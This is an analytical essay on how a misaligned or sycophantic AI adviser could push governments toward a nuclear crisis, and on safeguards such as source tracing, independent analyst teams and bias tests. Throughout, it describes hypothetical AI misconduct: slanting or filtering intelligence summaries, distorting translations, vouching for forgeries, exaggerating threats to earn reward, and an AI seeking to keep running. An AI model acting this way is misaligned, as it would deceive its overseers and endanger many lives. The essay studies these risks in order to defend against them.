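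In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so that a launch does not come as a surprise. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington half an hour earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received short notice through risk reduction channels. The notice was useful even from a government that American officials deeply distrusted, because launch-detection sensors cannot show whether such a missile has a nuclear warhead.

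### Calls that China did not take

In April 1998 the US and Chinese governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, and in 2008 they added a defence line. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, nobody in Beijing answered calls after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry turned down a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The defence line also needs 48 hours' notice before a call, so it can't be used to check a fear of an attack within the day.

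Accounts differ on what happened to that line after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended it, and that officials rarely used it after the two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Logogram describes it as dormant but not formally suspended.

Chinese specialists partly attribute the silence to a disagreement about what calls are for. An article on China-US Focus argues that the United States uses crisis management to excuse its military provocations, while China wants it to stop provoking crises. RSIS thinks a quick call could have resolved the balloon affair. That seems optimistic, because China said the balloon was for weather research and American officials would not have believed that explanation on the phone.

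If a government often ignores calls when it is merely angry, its silence is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose it ignores 70% of calls in an ordinary dispute and would ignore 90% before attacking. Silence is then only about 1.3 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary dispute, compared with 5 times in the earlier example. An adviser who reported the unanswered call without mentioning those of 2001 and 2023 would make the government's usual behavior look like a sign of attack.

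### India and Pakistan

The heads of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies have had a telephone line since 1971 and use it routinely. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Rajiv Ghai, India's head of military operations, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. The two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery for three more days.

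On the afternoon of 10 May the same two officers spoke and agreed to stop firing within an hour and a half. Each government has said that the other asked for the ceasefire, and they disagree about how much credit American officials deserve for phoning both capitals. The line worked well for arranging a halt that both governments were ready to accept, but it had not convinced Pakistan earlier that the first strikes were limited.

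The best-known case of a call misleading a leader also involved India and Pakistan. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from a Pakistani militant group were still fighting in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the call a week later, saying that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert for about a day and that American checks on callers had stopped the same man from reaching the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice.

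Mukherjee denied making the call. Officials on both sides confirmed that Zardari had received one but disagreed about where it came from. Pakistan's information minister said the caller's number belonged to the Indian foreign ministry. A year later, Dawn reported that investigators had traced the call to Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had used a smuggled phone in a Pakistani prison, but the evidence isn't public. The account of the alert rests mostly on unnamed officials, and no report suggests that Pakistan moved nuclear weapons.

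The hoax may not have been the only source of the fear. In her memoir, Rice recalls hearing that Pakistan expected an Indian attack and phoning Mukherjee, who said he was campaigning in his constituency and asked whether he would be there if India were about to go to war. He also told her that Pakistan's foreign minister had misunderstood some harsh words in a genuine call between the two ministers. Whatever caused the fear, Mukherjee's denial was useful because Rice could check where he was and pass the denial on to a government that might not have believed him.

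### Imitated voices and machine translation

The 2008 caller needed only a phone. In 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that somebody had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers and others. Those attempts reportedly failed, but the technique has improved since.

A dedicated encrypted line protects well against impostors, who would need the terminal and its keys. Staff who receive a call on an ordinary phone can hang up and call back on a number they already have. But leaders do use ordinary phones and messaging apps, and frightened people may skip the checks. A leader who knows how well AI imitates voices could also dismiss a genuine, reassuring call as a fake, a danger that has had less attention.

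Authentication establishes who is speaking, but it would not protect a leader from an AI inside his own government that distorted the other side's words while translating or summarising them. Under the 1963 arrangement the receiving side does the translating, so a misaligned AI in that job could drop a qualifying phrase, much as Bismarck did in 1870 when he shortened the account of his king's conversation. "We are not mobilising, but we will answer any attack" could reach the leader as "They say they will answer any attack". A human translator can reread the original of a written message, but there might be no time to play back a recording of a voice call made through a machine interpreter.

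### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI, which the White House called "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

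Progress has been slow since then. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel, which would let each promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

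The military memorandum has stalled too. Kommersant's *SCMP*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing wants the document but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about its scope. Chinese and US officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November but announced no text.

Even a working AI channel might carry little information. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. That gap matters less if the faulty AI works inside an intelligence agency, where officials could find the fault themselves. But they would then have to tell a rival government that an AI had biased their view of it. The admission would be embarrassing and would reveal how the agency uses AI, so the rival should find it more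 credible than a plain denial, especially if the government also cancelled the alert that the false reports had caused. No public description of the channel mentions using it for such admissions.

Researchers disagree about what the channel should look like. Lawfare's scenario, in which two governments have only minutes to deal with an out-of-control AI system, would require an emergency line. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' agreement on military encounters at sea. The two militaries held that agreement's annual meeting in Shanghai the same week Trump and Xi met, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Regular meetings have continued more reliably than crisis calls. But they involve fairly junior officers, and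 the experts Kommersant cites think such mechanisms suit collisions, not a nuclear crisis.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, has proposed CATALINK, a simple, secure messaging system that leaders could still use after an attack had damaged ordinary networks. It might include several nuclear states, but the institute's *CATALINK China* (2024) notes that China tends to use multilateral forums for publicity and prefers private, bilateral messages when it is worried about escalation. Sturdier equipment would help if a war or cyberattack cut the lines, but the lines were working in 1999, 2001 and 2023.

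### Whether a leader convinced of an attack would call

A leader who is thinking about striking first has a reason not to call, because the call might warn the enemy. Take the leader whose loss from striking first is 60 and from being struck first is 100, and who is 70% sure of an attack. Suppose that calling costs him surprise and raises his loss from striking first to 80. He can ask for the returning bombers described above:

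- If he strikes without calling, he loses 60.
- If he calls, there is a 21.5% chance that the bombers go home. His fear then falls to 16% and he waits. Otherwise it rises to 85% and he strikes, losing 80. His expected loss is about 66.
- If calling cost him no surprise, his expected loss would be about 51.

So this leader would call only if he thought the call would reveal little, and that is without counting the risk that an attack lands while he waits for an answer. When the enemy's forces can survive a first strike, surprise is worth less, so he loses less by calling.

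A leader might also misread what the other tells him. In July 1914 the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar, who were cousins, exchanged personal telegrams in English. One from the Kaiser led the Tsar to cancel an order for general mobilisation on 29 July, though his ministers and generals persuaded him to reinstate it the next day. In his reply the Tsar mentioned, apparently to reassure the Kaiser, that Russia had decided on its military measures five days earlier. The Kaiser took this as proof that his cousin had been mobilising behind his back.

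Personal acquaintance helps, since leaders give great weight to their own impressions of each other. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each might well believe the other on a call. But such trust can be misplaced, as Chamberlain's trust in Hitler was, and Trump leaves office in just over two years, after which his successor may not have the same relationship with Xi.

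A convinced leader probably wouldn't call, and if he did, he would give a bare denial little weight. The chances of a useful call are much better a few weeks earlier, when he only has a suspicion about some odd troop movements and risks little by asking. Later, the feared government has more reason to call than he does, provided it notices his fear and has something visible to offer.

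## Could an AI adviser bring about a nuclear crisis from peacetime conditions?

A misaligned AI adviser could plausibly persuade a government in peacetime to take military precautions, which can start a crisis by alarming the other side. Advice alone probably can't lead a calm leader to order a nuclear strike. In ordinary times the leader of a nuclear state doesn't expect an attack soon, so the adviser would first have to create the fear of one, and sceptical colleagues or a call to the other leader could then check that fear.

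### How much evidence a calm leader would need

For the leader in the earlier examples, striking first looks better than waiting once the probability of attack passes 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the leader starts at 1 in 10,000, or odds of about 0.0001, evidence of an attack needs a likelihood ratio of about 15,000 to reach that threshold. If the leader starts at 5%, as before, a ratio of about 28 is enough.

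These starting points are illustrative, because nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack in a given month. But the gap would be large with any reasonable figures. A calm leader who started at 1 in 1,000 would still need a ratio of about 1,500.

| Starting probability of attack | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 60% | Independent reports needed, at 1.5 each | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 100 |
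|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15,000 | 24 | 1% |
| 1% | 150 | 13 | 50% |
| 5% | 28 | 9 | 84% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 2 | 99% |

The last column shows roughly how much a single source could raise a careful leader's estimate that an attack is coming. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser would report an imminent attack when none was coming, through error or dishonesty. The report's likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1/0.01, or 100. Adding detail to the report doesn't raise this limit if a dishonest adviser could invent the detail. At that limit, the report would raise a worried leader's estimate from 5% to 84%, but a calm leader's from 0.01% to only 1%.

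Raising a careful leader's estimate from 0.01% to 60% takes evidence from several independent sources. Three sources with a likelihood ratio of 25 each would be enough, since 25 × 25 × 25 is 15,625. But if the same AI selected and summarised what all three found, the leader would in effect have one source, and the limit of 100 would apply again.

Real leaders don't do these calculations, and they could react too strongly or too weakly to the reports. A daily briefing with one mildly alarming item would supply the 24 reports in less than a month, and a leader who mistook them for independent evidence could become convinced on very little evidence. But if Jervis is right that decision-makers tend to hold on to a view for too long, most leaders who start out calm would remain so.

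### A darker long-term estimate

An adviser has the most freedom when forecasting what a rival will want in five or ten years, because nothing can quickly prove the forecast wrong. The main check is argument from other agencies, legislators and outside scholars, who have years to dispute a gloomy forecast. A president may also ignore it.

Even so, a gloomy forecast can reduce how convincing a later warning of attack needs to be. In the earlier model, raising the loss from waiting in peace from 0 to 50 cut the critical probability from 60% to 20%. A leader who initially puts the probability of attack at 0.01% would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 instead of 15,000, which is still far more than one adviser could supply.

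The adviser's gloomy forecast could also be right, and its most likely subject is AI itself. A government might fear that a rival's lead in AI will soon become permanent. Both governments might prefer a deal in which the leading country promises never to exploit its advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise once the advantage was large enough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead even well-informed governments to war.

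Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, ask whether such a fear could lead to preventive war between the United States and China. They give several reasons for doubt:

- Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. (This protection has probably weakened now that Trump and Xi discuss AI at summits.)
- An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme.
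- It is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

But they also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see the other side's AI improving itself very quickly.

Fear of losing the ability to retaliate would give a state a more direct reason to use nuclear weapons first. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat these methods. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified worry about a first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis.

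This makes the danger harder to guard against, because an honest adviser might raise the same alarm as a misaligned one. Reviewers also have less to check such an alarm against, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and public tests of AI systems predict little about how those systems would perform in war.

### Visible military measures

A leader needs much less fear of an attack to order a precaution than to order a strike. Suppose that being struck first is a loss of 100, and that raising the alert level is a loss of 0.1 but would reduce the loss from an attack by 20. The alert is worth ordering when the chance of attack is above 0.5% (0.1 / 20). Raising the leader's estimate from 0.01% to 0.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 50, which one trusted adviser could supply.

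An AI adviser can't disperse bombers or send submarines to sea on its own. Ministers and commanders have to agree, staff have to write the orders, and allies may have to give permission. Any of them could ask for the evidence. But these precautions are easier to approve than an attack, because they look prudent and a government can reverse them. The president may not even have to take part. Nixon did not attend the late-night meeting that raised the US alert level in October 1973.

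The most important check at this point is for someone to ask how the measure will look to the other side. General Perroots was not worried about this in November 1983, but his advice not to match the Soviet alert had the same effect as such a check.

### The adversary's reaction

The adviser has little influence over the other government, whose response depends on its own sensors, analysts and leader. That government will often do very little. If it does respond, it creates evidence that the adviser could never have produced, and independent sources report it accurately. Satellites photograph bombers moving to other airfields, ships detect submarines leaving port, and allies report reservists returning to their units.

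This is the main way around the gap in the evidence. Suppose the adviser has raised the leader's estimate to 1%, the government has raised its alert level, and the adversary has then done the three things just described. As in the earlier example of a single alert, the conclusion depends on how often a peaceful adversary would do them:

- If a frightened but peaceful adversary would often respond like this, each sign might have a ratio of 1.5, and all three together would raise the estimate from 1% to about 3%.
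- If the leader thinks that a peaceful adversary would hardly ever respond like this, each sign might seem to have a ratio of 9, and the estimate would rise to about 88%.

Even 3% is probably too high, because all three signs are responses to the same alert and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The leader's conclusion depends less on the reports of enemy moves than on a judgement about whether the enemy was responding to something the leader's own side did. Judging this means comparing the timing of both sides' moves, which is difficult because intelligence agencies study foreign forces and may know little about their own side's exercises. A government might well give this comparison to an AI, and a slanted answer would do more damage than a forged report.

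The nuclear strike might also come from the side that nobody deceived, if it came to fear an attack. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, warned in 1960 that looking "trigger-happy" was dangerous. According to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn reported that nearly all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that the Soviets might strike if they thought they were preempting an American attack. In May 1967 a false report led Egypt to move its army, and Israel struck first.

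This process could stop at several points. The adversary may recognise the precautions as nervousness or consider them insignificant. It may announce its own movements in advance. If its forces can survive an attack, it may not move them.

### The acute crisis and the order

Once both sides have raised their alert levels, a leader's estimate of the chance of attack may be 5% or higher even without the AI adviser's influence. A single trusted source could then raise it above 60%. The remaining checks are other advisers, if they have their own sources, and contact with the other leader.

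The adversary's reaction also makes a first strike less attractive, because dispersed forces are harder to destroy. If that raises the critical probability to 95%, a leader who starts at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 360 to reach it.

Only a human can order a nuclear launch, and in peacetime the warning sensors would detect no missiles. If intelligence points to an attack tomorrow, clear radar screens are a good reason to wait another hour, but they are not evidence that the attack won't come. Shanahan points out that a very large number of non-nuclear networks feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it, so it may be hard to know which sources are independent.

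### Peacetime, an existing crisis, and advisers on both sides

Starting from peacetime, the misaligned adviser needs all of these stages to succeed over weeks or months, while people can inspect its work and the adversary can decline to react. It seems far less likely to succeed in peacetime than in the other two settings.

In an existing crisis, leaders are already afraid and forces are already moving, so a small slant in an AI's advice could matter, and mere sycophancy might be enough. Nuclear-armed states get into such crises fairly often, as India and Pakistan did in 2019 and 2025. A slant that had no visible effect in peacetime could therefore become dangerous in a later crisis that the AI had no part in starting, if it had left the leader thinking the worst of the other side.

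If AI advisers influenced both governments, each could do harm while being much less biased than a lone adviser would have to be. In the earlier example of a spiral, each side's response rate was 0.8. Suppose a biased adviser raises one side's rate to 1.1. The product of the two rates is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the spiral still dies out. If both sides have such an adviser, the product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the steps keep growing. The two AIs wouldn't need to cooperate or share an aim, only to be biased in the same direction.

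Influencing two governments is harder than influencing one, and the United States and China use models from their own companies. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and smaller nuclear states might build on the same freely available models. Two honest advisers could also calm a crisis if each told its government how that government's last step had looked to the other side. No one has tested either effect with real officials.

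### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately starts. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. In the early 1960s, Kahn listed catalytic war as one of the ways a nuclear war might begin, along with accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice. During the Cold War, people mostly worried that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) mentioned predictions that petty dictators would soon be able to startle Americans with a nuclear explosion somewhere.

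No third party ever started a nuclear war between the superpowers, and many strategists considered the idea unworkable. The third party would have needed a bomb, and the superpowers would have had to blame each other for its use. The third party would also have had to expect to survive the war.

James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that technology may have made it easier for a third party, such as a terrorist group, to provoke a nuclear war than to get a nuclear weapon. The third party could try to corrupt the information that two governments use to judge each other. Johnson expects the risk to be greatest when leaders aren't behaving rationally. His summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, also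 describes a "double-sided" version, in which the third party attacks both states and each blames the other.

Johnson illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. In one, set during a period of tension, someone floods the internet with false information about the movement of one state's mobile missiles, and the other state launches what it believes is a preemptive strike. He acknowledges that analysts might prevent this by exposing the falsehood, or the accused government might do so by offering convincing assurances. The scenarios also go from a false belief to a strike in one or two steps. That is conceivable if leaders already see a 5% chance of an attack. In an ordinary month, false posts would have to multiply the odds of an attack by thousands, even though satellites showed the missiles in their usual places.

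A misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to prevent a nuclear war, because it would need data centres, electricity, spare parts and staff, and the war would probably destroy many of these. It could still help cause a war if its aim didn't depend on its own survival, or if it didn't foresee where its alarms would lead. The second seems more likely. An AI that learned to exaggerate threats because officials rewarded it for useful alerts could contribute to a war that it had no wish to start. Nobody would have intended that war, so it would not be a catalytic war, which a third party provokes deliberately.

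A foreign government that had secretly tampered with a rival's AI adviser would fit the Cold War idea much better. It would have a motive, and an adviser inside the rival's government could reach officials more easily than social media posts could. But the foreign government would still face the old problem of surviving the war it started.

### Forged evidence

In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Johnson treats the incident as a modern form of the catalytic danger. It shows that a crude fake can reach a minister in a nuclear-armed government. But Asif responded with a tweet, no report suggests that any forces moved, and the Israeli defence ministry soon said publicly that the story was fictitious.

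AI makes fakes cheaper and more convincing. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that a deepfake (a realistic false video, image or recording) could convince the leader of a nuclear state that a first strike was under way. She points out that Trump reposts deepfakes from his own phone. After a missile warning, American officials would check social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, so false material could reach them when they had only minutes to decide. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) also argues that synthetic content can influence early assessments and crisis briefings.

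Dumbacher's examples do not fully support her conclusion. In 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in 2023 another fake led people to believe that Putin had declared a full mobilisation. Neither is known to have changed a government's military decisions. The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 is a harder test, because both sides had nuclear weapons and were already fighting. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* describes them watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths", yet they agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

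A video also loses value as evidence when people know how easy it is to fake. Suppose a clip shows enemy generals discussing an attack, and an equally convincing fake would appear in one out of ten peaceful months. The clip should then multiply a leader's odds of an attack by at most 10. That would raise a calm leader's estimate of the probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the estimate of a leader already at 5% to about 34%. The second increase is serious in a crisis but still short of the threshold. The same doubt would weaken genuine evidence, such as a recording that cleared an accused government.

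In Dumbacher's most realistic example, an American leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake real Russian missile tests for the start of an attack. The deepfake would only have to change how the leader interpreted something that sensors had correctly reported. An AI adviser could mislead a leader in the same way.

Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that the remedy for deepfakes lies more in institutions than in digital tools. In an intelligence agency, that means people who know where a recording came from and are willing to vouch for it. If the agency gave that job to a misaligned AI, the AI could vouch for a forgery that wouldn't be convincing on its own.

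### Whether advice could be enough

The most direct argument against this scenario is that leaders would not let an AI make the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that no leader would hand over the decision or "blindly follow its advice" against the leader's own judgement, because politicians are confident in themselves and voters would punish one who proposed it. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian leaders, the commentary argues, are even less willing to share power. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

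This is a convincing case against delegation and a fairly good one against obedience. A calm president would almost certainly reject an AI's recommendation to launch a nuclear attack. But a president frightened by weeks of reports would not be acting against his own judgement if he ordered one.

The commentary accepts much of this. It lists misperception, arms races and faster weapons among the ways AI already makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, and it reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images. So it disagrees with Dumbacher less than the titles suggest. Both expect a human to give the launch order and worry about what that human will believe. They differ over how much attention to give AI inside the nuclear system. Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning, while the commentary calls measures to keep it away from nuclear weapons symbolic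 and would rather limit hypersonic missiles.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast had talked to several former heads of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, and found them all adamant about keeping a human in the loop. The speaker thought this missed the point, because AI is increasingly helping to identify threats and support decisions elsewhere in the nuclear system. The stage-by-stage assessment supports the speaker's view for a crisis, where one trusted source can be enough, and the commentary's view for peacetime, where advice can start the process but two governments have to continue it.

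An AI adviser could also make a mistaken war less likely. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI support should be compared with what a president has now. More AI tools might be an improvement, given how little time a president has after a warning of attack. An honest system could point out, faster than a tired staff, that the enemy's bombers had moved six hours after the president's own. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this would help, because governments rightly keep secret most of what a president would see in those minutes.

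## Safeguards for AI in the advice that reaches leaders

An agency may never find out whether its AI adviser is honest, so the most useful safeguards limit the damage if it isn't. Changing how analysts write estimates is the easiest safeguard, and it would also help against human mistakes. Keeping sources independent takes more staff, and testing the AI takes expertise that few governments have. International promises have helped least so far, because they mostly concern who gives the launch order.

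### Weighing each explanation of a warning

American estimates in 1984 confidently dismissed Soviet fears of attack. In its 1990 review of them, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a different way of writing estimates when national survival is at stake and the evidence conflicts. Analysts would describe each major interpretation in full and give it two weights: the probability that it is correct, and the harm to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board called this comparative risk assessment. For 1984 it listed three interpretations:

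- Soviet leaders were using propaganda to slow the American build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
- Rival factions in the Kremlin, or leaders with a failing economy to explain, found it useful to exaggerate the American threat.
- Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

The board accepted that a reasonable analyst at the time might have thought propaganda or infighting more likely than genuine fear. But wrongly dismissing a genuine fear was the most dangerous mistake an analyst could make, so the president still needed to know that the fear might be real.

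Analysts could easily go wrong in applying the method to a warning of attack. In 1984, wrongly believing that the Soviets were afraid would have done little harm, perhaps leading to a smaller exercise or some needless reassurance, but wrongly believing that an attack is coming could start a nuclear war. If analysts record only the harm of ignoring a true warning, the most frightening interpretation will always look urgent, however improbable it is. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned this way in 2001, saying that the government had to respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

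Analysts therefore also need to weigh the harm of wrongly believing each interpretation, which depends on what the leader is considering doing. The table uses the losses from earlier examples: 60 for striking first, 100 for being struck first, and 0.1 for an alert that would reduce the loss from an attack by 20. The last row adds an invented 1% chance that a needless alert starts a war with a loss of 100.

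| Response | Extra loss from ignoring a true warning | Extra loss from acting on a false one | Worth doing if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Raising the alert level | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Raising the alert level, counting the enemy's reaction | 19.9 | 1.1 | 5% |

For a first strike, the method's threshold is the same as the critical probability, but counting the enemy's reaction raises the threshold for the alert about tenfold. A calm leader who initially puts the probability of an attack at 0.01% would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 550, more than one trusted source could supply.

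Estimates written this way are longer and less decisive, and a president like Lyndon Johnson, who disliked uncertainty, might not read them. The board thought that no simple reorganisation would help unless policymakers insisted on such estimates.

An AI that drafts the estimate could also leave out innocent explanations. Officials can prevent some of this by writing a standard list of interpretations in peacetime. The list should always include the possibilities that the enemy is reacting to something our side did and that the alarming reports share one faulty source. Officials should also decide in advance how much weight each harm gets, because an adviser that controlled those weights could lower the threshold for acting without changing the evidence.

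The advisory board did not want more dissenting opinions or rival teams. It wrote that an estimate is "not the product of a governmental debating society". It had learned this from a bad experience, having proposed the exercise that produced Team B in 1976.

### Counting sources instead of reports

Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which would raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1% to 71%. Five summaries of one filtered source have a combined ratio of only 3, which would raise the estimate to 3%. If three of the five reports came through the same filter and two did not, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the estimate would rise to 21%. The five documents might look the same to the leader in all three cases.

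To tell these cases apart, reviewers have to trace claims back to the raw evidence:

1. Collectors give every intercept, image and agent's report a permanent identifier.
2. Whoever writes a summary, human or AI, attaches the identifiers to each claim.
3. A reviewer opens the originals and checks that they support the claim.
4. The reviewer counts the separate origins behind the conclusion, ignoring how many summaries repeat it.

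If KGB stations had followed the second step in 1984, Moscow would have seen that the information in an urgent cable about Greenham Common came from a newspaper. The method also works for secret agents, because an identifier can show that two reports come from the same person without naming him. If a foreign service refuses access to its source, as Germany did with Curveball, reviewers should treat everything from that source as one report.

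If 12 claims support an estimate and each takes 20 minutes to check, one reviewer needs four hours. Leaders can wait that long in a slow crisis but not after a missile warning.

Tracing the claims an AI made can't reveal what it omitted, and omission was the main fault in the Gulf of Tonkin reports. To find omissions, reviewers need to read a random sample of the material the AI left out. If one in ten omitted items contradicts the AI's conclusion, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 18%, and reviewers would have to read about 300 items to reach 95%. A small sample is therefore likely to catch heavy filtering but can miss the removal of a few crucial documents.

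Reviewers also need to know where AI was used. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a label might have stopped the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo much earlier. But an analyst who remembers a chatbot's conclusion and writes it in his own words may not think there is anything to disclose.

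New systems could undo some of this independence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes plans announced by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. That could help tired analysts a great deal. But if officers saw only the combined picture, a fault in the software would affect both the radar and satellite data, so they could no longer use one to check the other. Keeping the separate feeds visible would preserve most of the protection with few drawbacks.

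#### Analysts who work without the AI

An agency can also ask a small team to review unfiltered material and estimate the chance of an attack, without using the AI or seeing its answer. When the team's estimate differs widely from the AI's, reviewers should trace both back to their evidence rather than average them.

The main cost of a team of analysts who work without AI is their salaries, and agencies adopt AI partly to save on those. A team of ten could not read everything, so it should probably work only on whether an attack is imminent. It would lose its usefulness if an AI had already chosen which intercepts to translate, or if its members had all learned the job by using the AI. People without an AI can also exaggerate threats, as the U.S. Air Force did during the missile gap, so the agency should not assume that the team is right.

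#### Models from different developers

Using models from several companies makes it less likely that one developer's mistake, or a foreign government's tampering with one product, will affect every estimate. Suppose a model would certainly notice preparations for a real attack but raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet months, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a second model were equally accurate and made independent errors, both would raise a false alarm in only 1% of quiet months, giving a joint alarm a ratio of 100. But if the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, both would raise a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, and the ratio would be only 20.

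Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Agreement between two models shouldn't reassure anyone much, but disagreement gives reviewers a reason to look at the evidence. If both models read the same filtered reports, the second model adds almost nothing.

### Testing the adviser before use

Some AI for missile warning is fairly easy to test. According to Agahi, in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Engineers can run such software on records of real launches. No comparable record exists for an adversary's intention to start a nuclear war. Testers therefore mostly can't check whether an AI adviser's estimate of that intention is right, but they can check whether the estimate changes when it shouldn't.

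Testers can check whether an AI follows users' fears by giving it the same intelligence file from a worried user and from a doubtful one. All the users should say that they have seen only this file, so that their fear is not extra evidence, and some should give no opinion, to provide a baseline. If the AI tells the doubtful user there is a 10% chance that the threat is real and tells the worried user 25%, the user's mood has tripled the odds, as much as a report that was three times as likely to appear if the threat were real as if it were not. Testers need many runs because current models often give different answers to the same question.

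A separate test would check whether the AI leans toward alarm regardless of the user. Testers could reverse the roles in a file, so that the American bombers dispersing in one version are Russian in the other. An even-handed adviser should give similar answers to both leaders, apart from differences explained by real doctrine and forces. Testers could also use past scares whose outcomes are known, disguising names and dates so that the AI can't rely on memory, though this may fail because models are trained on a great deal of history. Most of these cases would be false alarms, so testers would need to add invented cases of real attack preparations. Otherwise, an adviser that never gave a warning would score well.

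A third kind of test would measure which reports an AI chooses to pass on. Testers would give it a file with equal numbers of alarming and reassuring reports, ask for a one-page briefing, and count how many of each kind it includes. An honest analyst might also choose more of the alarming ones because they matter more, so testers should compare the AI's briefing with those that experienced people write from the same file.

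Existing evaluations cover only parts of this. The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has no questions about how likely an attack is, the models in Payne's simulated crises played leaders rather than advising them, and researchers have measured sycophancy mostly in personal advice. No published evaluation seems to include any of the three tests for an AI adviser working with realistic intelligence files, so a government choosing a model today would have to build the tests itself.

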